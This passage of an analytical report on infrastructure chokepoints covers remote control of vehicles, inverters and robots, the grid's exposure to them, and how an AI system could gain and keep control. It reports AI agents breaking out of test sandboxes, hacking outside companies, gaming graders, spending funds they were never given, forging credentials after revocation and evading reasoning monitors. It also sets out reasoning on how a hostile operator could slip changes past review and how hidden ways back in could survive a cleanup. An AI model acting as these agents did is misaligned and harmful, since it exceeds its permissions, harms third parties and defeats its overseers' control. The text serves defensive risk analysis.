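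A vault shared by many developers is also a single point of failure. If 40 developers of equal size each kept their own users' tokens, a break-in at one would expose a fortieth of the tokens. If they all used the same vault, one break-in could expose all of them, although the vault's owner might guard it far better than a small developer could. Users may not know which company holds their permissions. Context.ai's agents, for example, reached other applications through a third company's service.

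Shutting down a compromised vault would also disrupt its customers. Salesforce (2026) disconnected Klue's app for every customer on June 17 until further notice, and those customers lost one sales tool. If a vault serving the 200 companies cancelled every connection, their agents would lose access to all five services until 100,000 people had logged in and clicked "allow" again.

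## Remote control of vehicles, machines and power equipment

Many tractors, buses and solar installations stay connected to their manufacturers, so seizing a chokepoint can also have physical effects. Manufacturers use these connections to diagnose faults remotely and install new software. A dealer can find and lock a stolen machine, and a lender can disable a car whose buyer has missed payments.

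### Observing, updating, disabling and steering

A remote link can give whoever controls it up to four powers.

| Power | What the maker uses it for | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Finding faults and tracking stolen machines | Follow people or watch through cameras |
| Update | Repairing and improving software | Install software that adds other powers |
| Disable | Locking stolen or unpaid machines | Stop many machines at once |
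| Steer | Helping a machine that is stuck | Choose where a working machine goes or how much power it delivers |

A link may carry only some of these powers. A simple GPS tracker, for example, can locate a tractor but can't stop it. The power to update is the broadest, because new software may add any of the other powers that the hardware allows. Most known cases involve disabling.

### Locked tractors and blocked inverters

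In 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth almost $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (Fylyppov and Lister, CNN) reports that the equipment traveled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely. According to Farm Equipment, the dealer, Agrotek, locked the machines, and GPS showed where they had gone. The dealer could track and disable the machines, but nobody remotely drove them back. All of these details come from a single unnamed businessman.

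In this case, the rightful owner blocked use of the equipment. But a machine that accepts a lock command from its dealer would presumably also accept one from an intruder using the dealer's login.

In November 2024, some solar owners in the United States found that their inverters had stopped working. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and the grid use. The blocked inverters came from Deye, a Chinese company. Sol-Ark, a US company, also sells Deye inverters under its own name. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* quotes a Sol-Ark statement that pointed to Deye as responsible and concerned inverters Sol-Ark had not supplied. The cause seems to have been a dispute over who could sell Deye's products in the United States.

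Deye replied in heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only "a few inverters" had displayed a message, all of them in the United States, and that it had not controlled them remotely. BornCity reports that only inverters without an internet connection kept working. If so, the block depended on the connection, even if nobody at Deye sent a command that day.

### Turbines that kept turning and taxis that stopped

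On February 24, 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, intruders disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that they got into the network's management system through a misconfigured remote-access device. They then sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, which overwrote data in the modems' memory. Most of the losses outside Ukraine came within about 45 minutes. Viasat found no sign that the intruders had used its update channel.

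A factory reset could repair the modems, but replacing them was often quicker, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones by March 30.

The German company Enercon used the same satellite service to monitor wind turbines. Enercon said in a statement published by Evwind that the attack affected 5,800 turbines in central Europe with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts (GW). They kept producing electricity in automatic mode. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reports that Enercon had reconnected over 95% of them by April 19, nearly eight weeks after the attack. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defense center CCDCOE, describes the turbines as offline for several weeks, but only their monitoring was offline.

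Driverless taxis in Wuhan, China, did much worse on the evening of March 31, 2026, when about a hundred cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic, some of them on elevated roads. An article on the Chinese news site ifeng, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes this to a loss of contact with Baidu's cloud platform. The cars' software responded with a minimal-risk maneuver, which in this case meant stopping where they were. Several drivers rear-ended stopped cars, and some passengers waited almost two hours for the police to get them off an elevated road. Police reported no injuries, according to AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

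This explanation is likely but unconfirmed. The police's preliminary finding was only a "system failure", and FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not published the cause in September. It also quotes a passenger who heard about a network fault from customer service, opened the door and walked away.

Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day and restarted it in some suburbs in August. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China also suspended robotaxi permits for several months. The suspensions lasted far longer than the fault and affected companies that had nothing to do with it.

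An industry source quoted by FintecDaily compared the incident to one in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights and Waymo's driverless cars halted. Stopping is sensible when one car can't determine how to proceed, but a hundred cars stopping together block the roads.

Enercon's turbines kept working after they lost their communications link because they could regulate themselves. If the cars in Wuhan did stop because they lost their link, anyone able to cut it could have disabled them without being able to send them commands.

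### A bus inside a mountain

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL, both electric, inside a mountain where no outside signal could reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong has direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. This access runs over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to the system that controls the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could use it to stop a bus or leave it unable to run. Ruter does not describe any way to drive one remotely.

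The VDL bus could not be updated remotely. The cameras on both buses were offline, so nobody could use them to watch passengers from outside.

Yutong replied, as quoted by Newsday, that it encrypts the data and uses it only for maintenance and improvement. This addresses remote observation but not Ruter's main concern, which was that the buses could be disabled remotely. Yutong's promise about its own conduct also doesn't protect against an intruder who gets into its systems. Experts had already found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, though the platform's owner has since fixed them. The platform has other customers too, so buying from a different bus maker might not have avoided it.

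Ruter also found that the Yutong bus is easy to isolate, because its critical systems have only one connection to the outside. Ruter is building firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals so that its staff can inspect updates before they reach the bus. The experts it consulted compared today's buses to cars from 2016 and expect later models, with more automated driving, to be harder to isolate. Fortune (2025) notes that Yutong has sold tens of thousands of vehicles outside China, many of them to operators that may never run a test like Ruter's.

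### Mowers, vacuums and humanoids

Most of the recent evidence that machines can be steered remotely comes from researchers studying household robots. Clubic's *Tondeuse robot piratée* (2026) reports that one of these researchers found the same built-in password on every Yarbo robot mower sold. The password gave access to the cameras and controls of several thousand mowers from anywhere on the internet.

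A digital certificate taken from one Shark robot vacuum could authorize commands on other Shark vacuums in the same Amazon cloud region, according to *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026). The flaw resembles the one Mollema found at Microsoft, where a token from his own test tenant worked in other customers' tenants. A researcher reported the Shark flaw in March 2026, and it was still unpatched in July.

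In September, researchers disclosed 14 flaws in the online services of another mower maker, Mammotion. According to Olivier (2026), in *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance*, some allowed remote control, and an attacker could have collected details of about 337,000 accounts. That figure counts accounts, not mowers an attacker could have controlled.

TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all of the robot maker Energize Lab's active robots, which were also open to remote takeover.

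Attackers can take over some robots only by going near each one. A flaw in Unitree's G1 humanoid, for example, gave full control without a password, but only within Bluetooth range. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a December roundup of such flaws, describes the practical risk to most British households as small. Makers have fixed only some of the flaws.

Steering machines also takes more work than disabling them. The same lock command works on every tractor, but someone driving 5,000 mowers has to guide each one around different trees. A human crew would need thousands of drivers, while an AI system could assign a copy of itself to each mower. Self-driving machines would take even less effort. For example, an intruder who could set robotaxis' destinations wouldn't need to steer them.

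### How many solar panels would have to switch off?

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from second to second, so operators keep a reserve that responds automatically when a large power station fails. According to a document from Italy's energy regulator, ARERA (2025), operators in continental Europe have historically sized this reserve for a sudden loss or surplus of 3 GW, roughly the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. The change log in ENTSO-E's *SAFA Policy on Load Frequency Control and Reserves* (2025) shows that the operators amended the article on sizing in December 2025, so the exact figure may have changed, but 3 GW is still a useful yardstick.

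A report by the consultancy DNV for the trade body SolarPower Europe concluded that an attack on 3 GW of capacity could significantly affect Europe's grid. According to Energy Global's *New report*, DNV also found that over a dozen manufacturers control significantly more than 3 GW.

Suppose a maker can reach inverters with a capacity of *C* gigawatts, and they are running at a share *u* of that capacity. The fraction that would have to switch off at once to remove 3 GW is

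$$f=\frac{3}{C\,u}.$$

The table gives this fraction for makers of four hypothetical sizes.

| Capacity the maker can reach | At full output | At 60% of full output | At 20% of full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 60% | 100% | Impossible |
| 10 GW | 30% | 50% | Impossible |
| 30 GW | 10% | 17% | 50% |
| 100 GW | 3% | 5% | 15% |

A maker that can reach only slightly more than 3 GW poses little threat by itself, because its inverters will almost never all run at full output together. The largest makers probably belong toward the bottom of the table. Huawei and Sungrow supplied more than half the world market in 2023, according to a Wood Mackenzie figure in PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe*.

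Some platforms manage inverters from more than one brand. Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* describes flaws in two platforms, run by Solarman and Deye, that together coordinate about 195 GW of solar power worldwide. If a tenth of that capacity were in continental Europe and running at 60% output, an attacker would have to switch off about 26% of the European share to remove 3 GW of generation.

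The calculation assumes that every inverter is online. If a quarter of them never connect to the internet, the 30 GW maker would have to switch off 22% of the remaining inverters when panels are at 60% output, rather than 17% of all of them. Switching off inverters at night would remove no solar power from the grid because the panels produce none then.

The loss also has to be sudden. If 3 GW disappeared evenly over 45 minutes, about the time it took most of Viasat's modems outside Ukraine to drop out, the grid would lose 67 megawatts a minute. Grid operators already handle much faster changes when the sun sets. Likewise, if Enercon's turbines had been running at 30% of capacity and had shut down when they lost their link, Europe would have lost 3.3 GW, but probably too gradually to use up the reserve.

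Losing more than 3 GW doesn't necessarily cause a blackout, because when the reserve runs out, a defense plan automatically starts cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. ENTSO-E (2022), the association of European grid operators, has analyzed that plan for imbalances of up to 44 GW. At 60% output, the 30 GW maker could remove at most 18 GW, while the 100 GW maker could remove 44 GW by switching off 73% of its inverters. Some smaller imbalances could still do great harm, particularly if the lost capacity were concentrated in one area.

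Recovery would depend on what the command had done. If it only switched the inverters off, owners might be able to turn them on again by hand. If it overwrote their software, as happened with Viasat's modems, an electrician might have to visit each inverter. At 10 kilowatts per home, 30 GW is 3 million inverters. If each visit took half an hour, 5,000 electricians working eight-hour days would need more than five weeks.

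### Trains that locked themselves

Disconnecting a machine from the network doesn't help if its software already contains the instruction to stop. In 2022, several trains built by the Polish company Newag stopped working while at an independent workshop, SPS. INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer* describes how SPS hired three members of the hacking group Dragon Sector, who got the trains running again after studying the trains' software for two months.

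The hackers reported in 2023 that the software kept a train from moving after it had stood idle for more than ten days. According to Railway Supply, they also found versions that locked a train parked at certain locations, including the workshops of SPS and other repair companies. Nobody had to send a command, because the train detected the conditions itself.

Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system". BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* reports that 20,000 pages of instructions do not mention one. Newag sued the hackers and the workshop.

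The rail operator, Lower Silesian Railways, temporarily lost the use of its six longest trains. It had other trains to run, so passengers got a reduced timetable and crowded carriages rather than no service. A mixed fleet gives this protection as long as the different models don't share an update platform or controller.

Firewalls like Ruter's would not have stopped these locks, though inspecting the software before installing it might have. Undocumented hardware could also get around a firewall. In 2025, sources told Reuters that they had found unlisted communication devices in some Chinese inverters, as PV Tech reported. The sources did not name the makers or say how many they had found, so it is unclear how common the devices are.

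The VDL bus can't receive updates remotely, so nobody can send it hostile software that way. But a mechanic presumably has to install every update in person, so even an urgent flaw may go unfixed for weeks.

### Rules on remote access

The United States has restricted several kinds of connected equipment through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorize most electronic devices before companies can import or sell them. The FCC stopped authorizing new foreign-made drones in December 2025 and new foreign-made home routers in March 2026, with some exceptions (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, 2026). In July it did the same for new foreign-made inverters and advanced robots, including humanoids and robot dogs (Miller, *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots*, 2026).

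The inverter rule covers devices that feed the grid and can communicate remotely, by cable or wirelessly. *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) reported in August that the FCC had narrowed the July version. Inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit are now exempt.

*The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) points out that the FCC used to name risky suppliers and now restricts whole categories of foreign products, which catches suppliers that nobody has thought to name. But the rule depends on where a device is made, not on who can send it commands. A US company's robot counts as foreign if it is assembled abroad, while a US-made device could still receive commands from a compromised server. Models that are already authorized can stay on sale, so the rules leave existing fleets and their remote links in place.

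SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* recommends that large numbers of small solar systems in the EU should be controlled only from places judged as secure as the EU. High-risk companies would need solutions that the authorities approve and monitor. The trade body also wants mandatory security standards for the solar industry. PV Tech notes that China has gone further, with rules from 2019 that prohibit remote control of devices on its power grid.

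A location rule would make it harder for a foreign government to order a manufacturer to switch off Europe's panels. It would offer less protection against an intruder, or a misaligned AI system, inside a server in Germany. Mandatory security standards would help more against those threats.

China's proposed safety standard for self-driving cars, completed in draft in June 2026, would require a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication becomes unstable or remote assistance fails. If the standard works as intended, cutting the cloud link should no longer leave a hundred taxis stranded on Wuhan's ring roads. The standard would not stop cars from carrying out a false command that arrived over a working link.

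## From access to lasting control

An intruder who sent one false command to all of Baidu's taxis in Wuhan would control them only until somebody cut the link. Control of a society would have to reach much further and last much longer. A hostile AI system with access to a chokepoint would still have to reach enough machines, send them commands that served its purpose, and stay in place when the owners tried to remove it. It would also have to deal with people who can disconnect machines, refuse orders or use force. How much of this the system would still have to do depends partly on where it starts.

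### Intruder, agent or operator

An AI system might start as an outside intruder. To change the infusion pumps in the earlier example, it would have to break into the manufacturer as a human hacker would, and each step would give the manufacturer a chance to notice.

It might instead be an agent with delegated permissions, like the one in the hospital pharmacy. This agent can order drugs without breaking into anything. But it can normally use only the permissions of the people it works for, so it would still have to break in to command the manufacturer's pumps.

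An AI system might also be a trusted operator inside a provider. Suppose the manufacturer uses one to write the pumps' software and run its releases. If that system wrote a hostile change, the company's own release process would build it, sign it and offer it to 600,000 pumps. The system would not need to steal a key or know how to hack. The amount of infrastructure work that companies give to AI therefore matters as much as how well AI can hack.

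The main obstacle for a hostile operator is review by others. Suppose reviewers catch a hostile change 95% of the time. If they recognize the first one they catch as an attack and remove the system responsible, that system has a 5% chance of ever getting a hostile change through. If they treat each one as an ordinary bug, fix it and leave the system in place, the chance rises to 64% after 20 attempts.

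### What AI systems have done so far

AI systems have already acted from all of these positions, though no known incident was an attempt to take control of society. The most serious involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents searched for answers to a cybersecurity test in July 2026. They were supposed to work separately and offline, but they got onto the internet and shared discoveries on an improvised message board. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and some private data. By July 19 they also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

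OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it, so some continued the attack for days without improving their scores. OpenAI also found cheating on tasks unrelated to security. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI agents, told Insurance Journal (*OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked*, 2026) that this was more worrying because it suggests the cheating isn't confined to tests that reward hacking.

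OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins, and the company later found a fourth. In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment online.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
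- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, where it was public for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One of them leaked credentials that Claude used to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realized that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

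Anthropic at first considered the three cases it knew of closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude kept describing its targets as simulated. It revised that judgment in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to recklessness and to biased reasoning that favored whatever conclusion let the task continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

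Other developers have had similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took a series of unauthorized actions online.

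Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent some of the money to complete a task. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In another, a "highly persistent" model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request.

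An OpenAI agent that someone had asked to research medical spending also broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on June 19, 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent retrieved non-public data and could make the server carry out its instructions. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or set up continuing access. The company had recorded the incident internally by August 12 but did not email the Australian agency until September 10, 83 days after the breach. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about the delay.

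Anthropic's finding that Claude hid nothing doesn't hold for AI agents in general. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog kept by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. In October, an OpenAI model assigned to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

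### The Kiro incident at Amazon

Amazon's December 2025 incident is the closest of these to the trusted operator case. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding tool, Kiro, decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used, which caused a 13-hour outage. An Amazon employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening.

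Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the outage to a person's mistake in setting access permissions, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual command. The outage affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. Amazon denies the newspaper's report of a second outage. Since the outage, it has required a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

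The two versions of the December outage can both be right, because a person gave the tool too much permission and the tool used it. The case is still relevant to seizure under Amazon's explanation, since a hostile operator would benefit from the same mistake. But a 13-hour failure of a billing tool is weak evidence about what such an operator could do to Amazon's control planes.

Most of the other incidents happened in tests without the safeguards that public products have. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Judging an ordinary chatbot by these incidents would therefore probably overstate its risk. They are more relevant to developers' internal use of models, where unreleased systems are often the most capable and the safeguards may be weaker.

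### Reach and useful commands

Mythos 5's package reached far fewer machines than the hostile versions of LiteLLM, largely because LiteLLM was already popular and its own package had a name new to the registry. The research model scanned 9,000 targets to get into one company. An AI system can gain access this way many times without reaching a large part of society, unless one of the systems it enters is a chokepoint. Separate keys and accounts for each customer limit how far the AI system can reach. Quick detection also helps, as when PyPI's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's package.

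The system also needs commands that are useful to it. Chin and colleagues argue that anyone in control has to sense what is happening, decide what to do and act, with enough capacity to handle whatever gets in the way. A person or AI system that had seized the pump manufacturer's update channel could act on every pump, but might not know which ones were attached to patients or whether a command had worked. The Medicare agent could command a server, but that server produced statistics, so controlling it gave the agent no obvious power over anyone's treatment.

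An AI system that can't issue a command might get a person to issue it. Thapa and colleagues imagine a power grid whose operators use an AI assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with the documents the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired operator with little time accepts it. A misaligned assistant could make the same recommendation without any tampering.

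Limits built into the equipment can block such commands, whoever sends them. If a pump's hardware caps its flow rate, for example, even hostile software can't push the flow above that cap.

Running many machines also takes coordination, and OpenAI's agents were only moderately good at it. They divided up the work and shared what they found, but one group clogged a queue that another needed and ignored its requests to pause. Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data, so a hostile system can't assume that every copy of a model will join it.

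### Staying after the owners notice

Each Claude run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The activity at OpenAI lasted much longer because the message board preserved the agents' discoveries after individual runs ended.

The first message appeared on May 12. An internal team noticed the board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security incident didn't know how significant these findings were. On July 4, the agents overloaded the service that hosted the board. OpenAI's security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the board. On July 8, the day the rebuild was completed according to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet and had started a new board. Five days later they obtained the service's signing key and forged administrator credentials.

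Revocation failed here because OpenAI resumed the tests while the service still had weaknesses the agents could exploit, so they could replace whatever access the company cancelled. The activity ended after an alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop the test runs. OpenAI later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

An intruder can also prepare for revocation by creating spare accounts and hidden ways back in. Suppose it has 20 of these, and defenders have an independent 90% chance of finding each one. The chance that they find all 20 is

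$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12.$$

A second, equally good search raises the chance to 82%, and a third to 98%. But this works only if the intruder can't add new ones between searches, which is a good reason to cut off the intruder's access before cleaning up.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes the same order for catastrophic cases. Responders would first contain the AI system by denying it what it needs to operate, then eliminate the threat before lifting the restrictions. Otherwise the system might restart from dormant copies on other devices. Gruetzemacher lists data centers, networks, robots, factories and electric power as what an AI system would need to operate at global scale, though it might survive locally with only some of them.

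If an AI system runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can shut it down by stopping its programs, a weakness that human hackers don't have. To survive, the system would have to copy itself to computers it controlled or gain control over the people and systems that could stop it. Claude did not try to copy itself to outside computers in the three cases that Anthropic reported in July. Concentration may help defenders find a copy, because a large model needs a lot of specialized hardware and five companies own most of it. That advantage disappears if the hostile system has seized those companies' control planes.

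Detection is the weak point. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But when Anthropic tested monitors on its own cases, one that reads the model's reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Outsiders also depend on disclosure, since they can't revoke access they don't know about. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed an earlier incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters had reported it.

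### People who can disconnect, refuse or fight

Technicians can pull network cables, officials can refuse orders, and police and soldiers can enter a data center. At the end of every AI incident described here, people or ordinary security systems could still stop the activity.

A hostile system could get past these people by keeping them from finding out, as the SolarWinds hackers did, or by sending orders that seem to come from the right superior, as Luttwak's plotters do. Something like the second happened on a small scale among the OpenAI agents. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization. A human employee could at least have phoned a manager, though perhaps over a system that the intruder also controlled.

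Keeping control by force is much harder. An AI system without robots or loyal soldiers can't keep a determined army out of a building. It could try to seize military robots, as in the Forethought coup scenario, but no incident so far comes close to this.

People's dependence on the infrastructure a hostile AI system controls may protect the system better than force would. Gruetzemacher points out that shutting down electric power to contain an AI system could kill people on life support, and argues that leaders will order drastic measures more readily if they expect the harm to be manageable. A government that could switch off a seized cloud provider might leave it running because hospitals depend on it.

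That would still not make the loss of control permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing work to AI is not enough to disempower people permanently while they keep the right to decide, other options, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. The hostile system would have to remove people's realistic ways of regaining control as well as the current controls.

### The main cases compared

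The table covers cases in which someone used a chokepoint without permission, followed by the main incidents caused by AI systems.

| Case | Reach | Control gained | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers, with break-ins at about 100 companies and 9 agencies | Hidden access to networks | About 9 months | Discovery |
| Viasat, 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems | Management commands | About 45 minutes for most losses outside Ukraine | The commands disabled the modems |
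| Storm-0558, 2023 | 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts | Forged logins, used to read email | Several weeks | Microsoft revoked the key |
| Grok, May 2025 | The chatbot's users on X | One instruction to the model | Under 2 days | xAI reversed the edit |
| Drift, 2025 | More than 700 potentially affected organizations | Customers' tokens, used mainly to copy records | About 12 days for Salesforce | Revocation of the tokens |
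| Stryker, March 2026 | About 80,000 devices | The command to erase them | About 3 hours | The devices were blank |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Over 119,000 downloads | Theft of keys and a back door | 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI blocked the versions |
| Kiro at Amazon, December 2025 | One service in one region | Permissions the tool already had | 13 hours | Amazon restored the service |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | 15 systems | Hidden code and entry to one company's database | About an hour on PyPI | PyPI removed the package |
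| Medicare portal, June 2026 | One server | Instructions to the server | One morning | No sign of continuing access |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Dozens of servers and a research cluster | Administrator access | 11 days after the rebuild | OpenAI stopped the test runs |

None of these cases combined a very wide reach with the power to keep sending new commands after the owners noticed. At Viasat and Stryker, the attackers' own commands destroyed their means of control. The SolarWinds hackers kept their access longest, but they stayed quiet and used only a small part of it. Optimizely's attackers kept changing their commands, but those commands worked only within web pages.

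The table probably makes seizure look briefer than it is, because it can't include undiscovered cases. In addition, the attackers wanted secrets, money or destruction, and the AI systems were working to finish their tasks. Their failure to keep control is therefore only modest evidence about an attacker whose main aim is to keep it.

### When the owners can't rebuild

One objection to the worry about lasting control is that owners can rebuild, as Maersk did after NotPetya and Stryker did after its devices were wiped. On this view, someone who seizes a chokepoint may hold it for a week, but its owners still have the buildings, the staff and legal backing.

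This is convincing when the owners can rebuild from something the intruder doesn't control. Stryker's attackers controlled its device-management tenant, but Microsoft, which ran the service, was still working normally. Rebuilding is much harder when it depends on the captured system. For example, the pump manufacturer might need to log in to its cloud provider to restore its identity provider, but need the identity provider to log in. Its backups might be in the same cloud account, and its clean software might come through the same update channel. Laravel had a mild version of this problem when only Cloudflare could unlock its addresses.

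Even with clean backups, the owners have to rebuild faster than the intruder can retake what they have rebuilt. Suppose the manufacturer's 300 hospitals are all compromised, and technicians can restore 10 a day. Without interference they would finish in 30 days. If the intruder retakes 1% of the restored hospitals each day, the work takes about 36 days. If it retakes 5% a day, the number of clean hospitals levels off at

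$$\frac{10}{0.05}=200,$$

and the technicians never finish. The break-even rate is about 3.3% a day. Disconnecting the restored hospitals from the captured update channel would bring the rate close to zero, if they could work without it.

Defenders may also need AI to rebuild. During the July attack, Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own machines to help counter the breach, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). A company that relied on a closed model would have needed its provider to stay available and trustworthy. If the hostile system were inside that provider, the company might be asking that same system to help remove itself.

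Lost skills could take even longer to restore. If a manufacturer of hospital pumps had let AI agents write and run its systems for ten years, it might have clean backups in a vault but few employees who understood them. It could hire and train people, but hospitals would need working pumps in the meantime.

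## Designs that limit how far one compromise reaches

The pump manufacturer can prepare for a compromise by dividing its systems so that no single command reaches all 600,000 pumps, and by keeping clean copies of its software where an intruder can't get at them. Large cloud providers already use many designs like these, but they built most of them to guard against accidents.

Protection against accidents makes a service reliable, so that it keeps working when parts of it fail. Resistance to seizure prevents people without authority from getting the service to accept their commands. A service can have one without the other. For example, an update channel that never breaks down would still deliver hostile updates after a seizure. Unlike accidents, intruders can also adapt, by looking for whatever the separate parts still share or by waiting for a better opportunity.

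### Cells, zones and regions

A cell is a complete copy of a service that handles only some of its customers. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. The cell router, a thin layer of software, sends each customer's requests to the right cell. A bad command run in one cell affects 10% of customers if there are ten equal cells, and 1% if there are a hundred. But with a hundred cells, the provider has a hundred copies to run and loses some economies of scale.

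Amazon also divides its cloud by place. Each region contains several availability zones, which don't share power and are far enough apart that one storm shouldn't hit two of them. *On building scalable control planes* (Van der Merwe, 2026) describes how Amazon split the control plane for its virtual servers, first giving each zone its own control plane and databases, and later dividing each zone into cells. Both projects took years because engineers had to change every piece of code that used the database.

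The divisions work best when requests don't cross them. Suppose a request passes through five services, each with copies in three zones, and one zone has a fault that automatic checks miss. If each service picks a zone at random, the request has a (2/3)⁵ chance of avoiding the fault, or about 13%. If it stays in the zone where it started, the chance is 67%. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* uses this arithmetic to explain why some of Amazon's basic services keep traffic inside one zone.

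Cloudflare discovered a hidden dependency among its three core data centers in Oregon on November 2, 2023, when the largest one lost power. According to *Three Data Centers, One Failure Domain* (Tokar, 2026), most of the control plane kept running at the other two. But two systems for processing logs and analytics ran only in the failed building, and services with copies in all three buildings depended on them. Cloudflare had tested shutting down the other two buildings, separately and together, but never the whole of the largest one.

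An intruder would look for anything that reaches across cells, such as the cell router or the control plane that creates cells and moves customers between them. Regions have shared parts too. AWS re:Post's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1* notes that Northern Virginia hosts the control planes of numerous global services. The simplest crossing is an administrator's login that works everywhere, because dividing a system into cells doesn't limit what an intruder can reach with that login.

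### Rolling out a change in stages

A staged rollout applies a change to a few machines first, and to the rest only if those stay healthy. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* reports Amazon's minimum waiting times as one hour after the first small test, 12 hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group. Deploying a typical service takes four or five business days.

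Suppose the pump manufacturer sends an update to 1% of its pumps, then to 10%, 50% and 100%, with a day between stages. The damage from a fault depends on how soon somebody notices it and stops the rollout.

| Fault noticed after | Share of pumps affected | Number of pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1% | 6,000 |
| 30 hours | 10% | 60,000 |
| 54 hours | 50% | 300,000 |
| More than 72 hours | 100% | 600,000 |

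A rare fault may not show up in the first stage. If it affects one pump in 10,000, there is only a 45% chance that at least one of the first 6,000 pumps has it. Among 60,000 pumps, the chance is over 99%.

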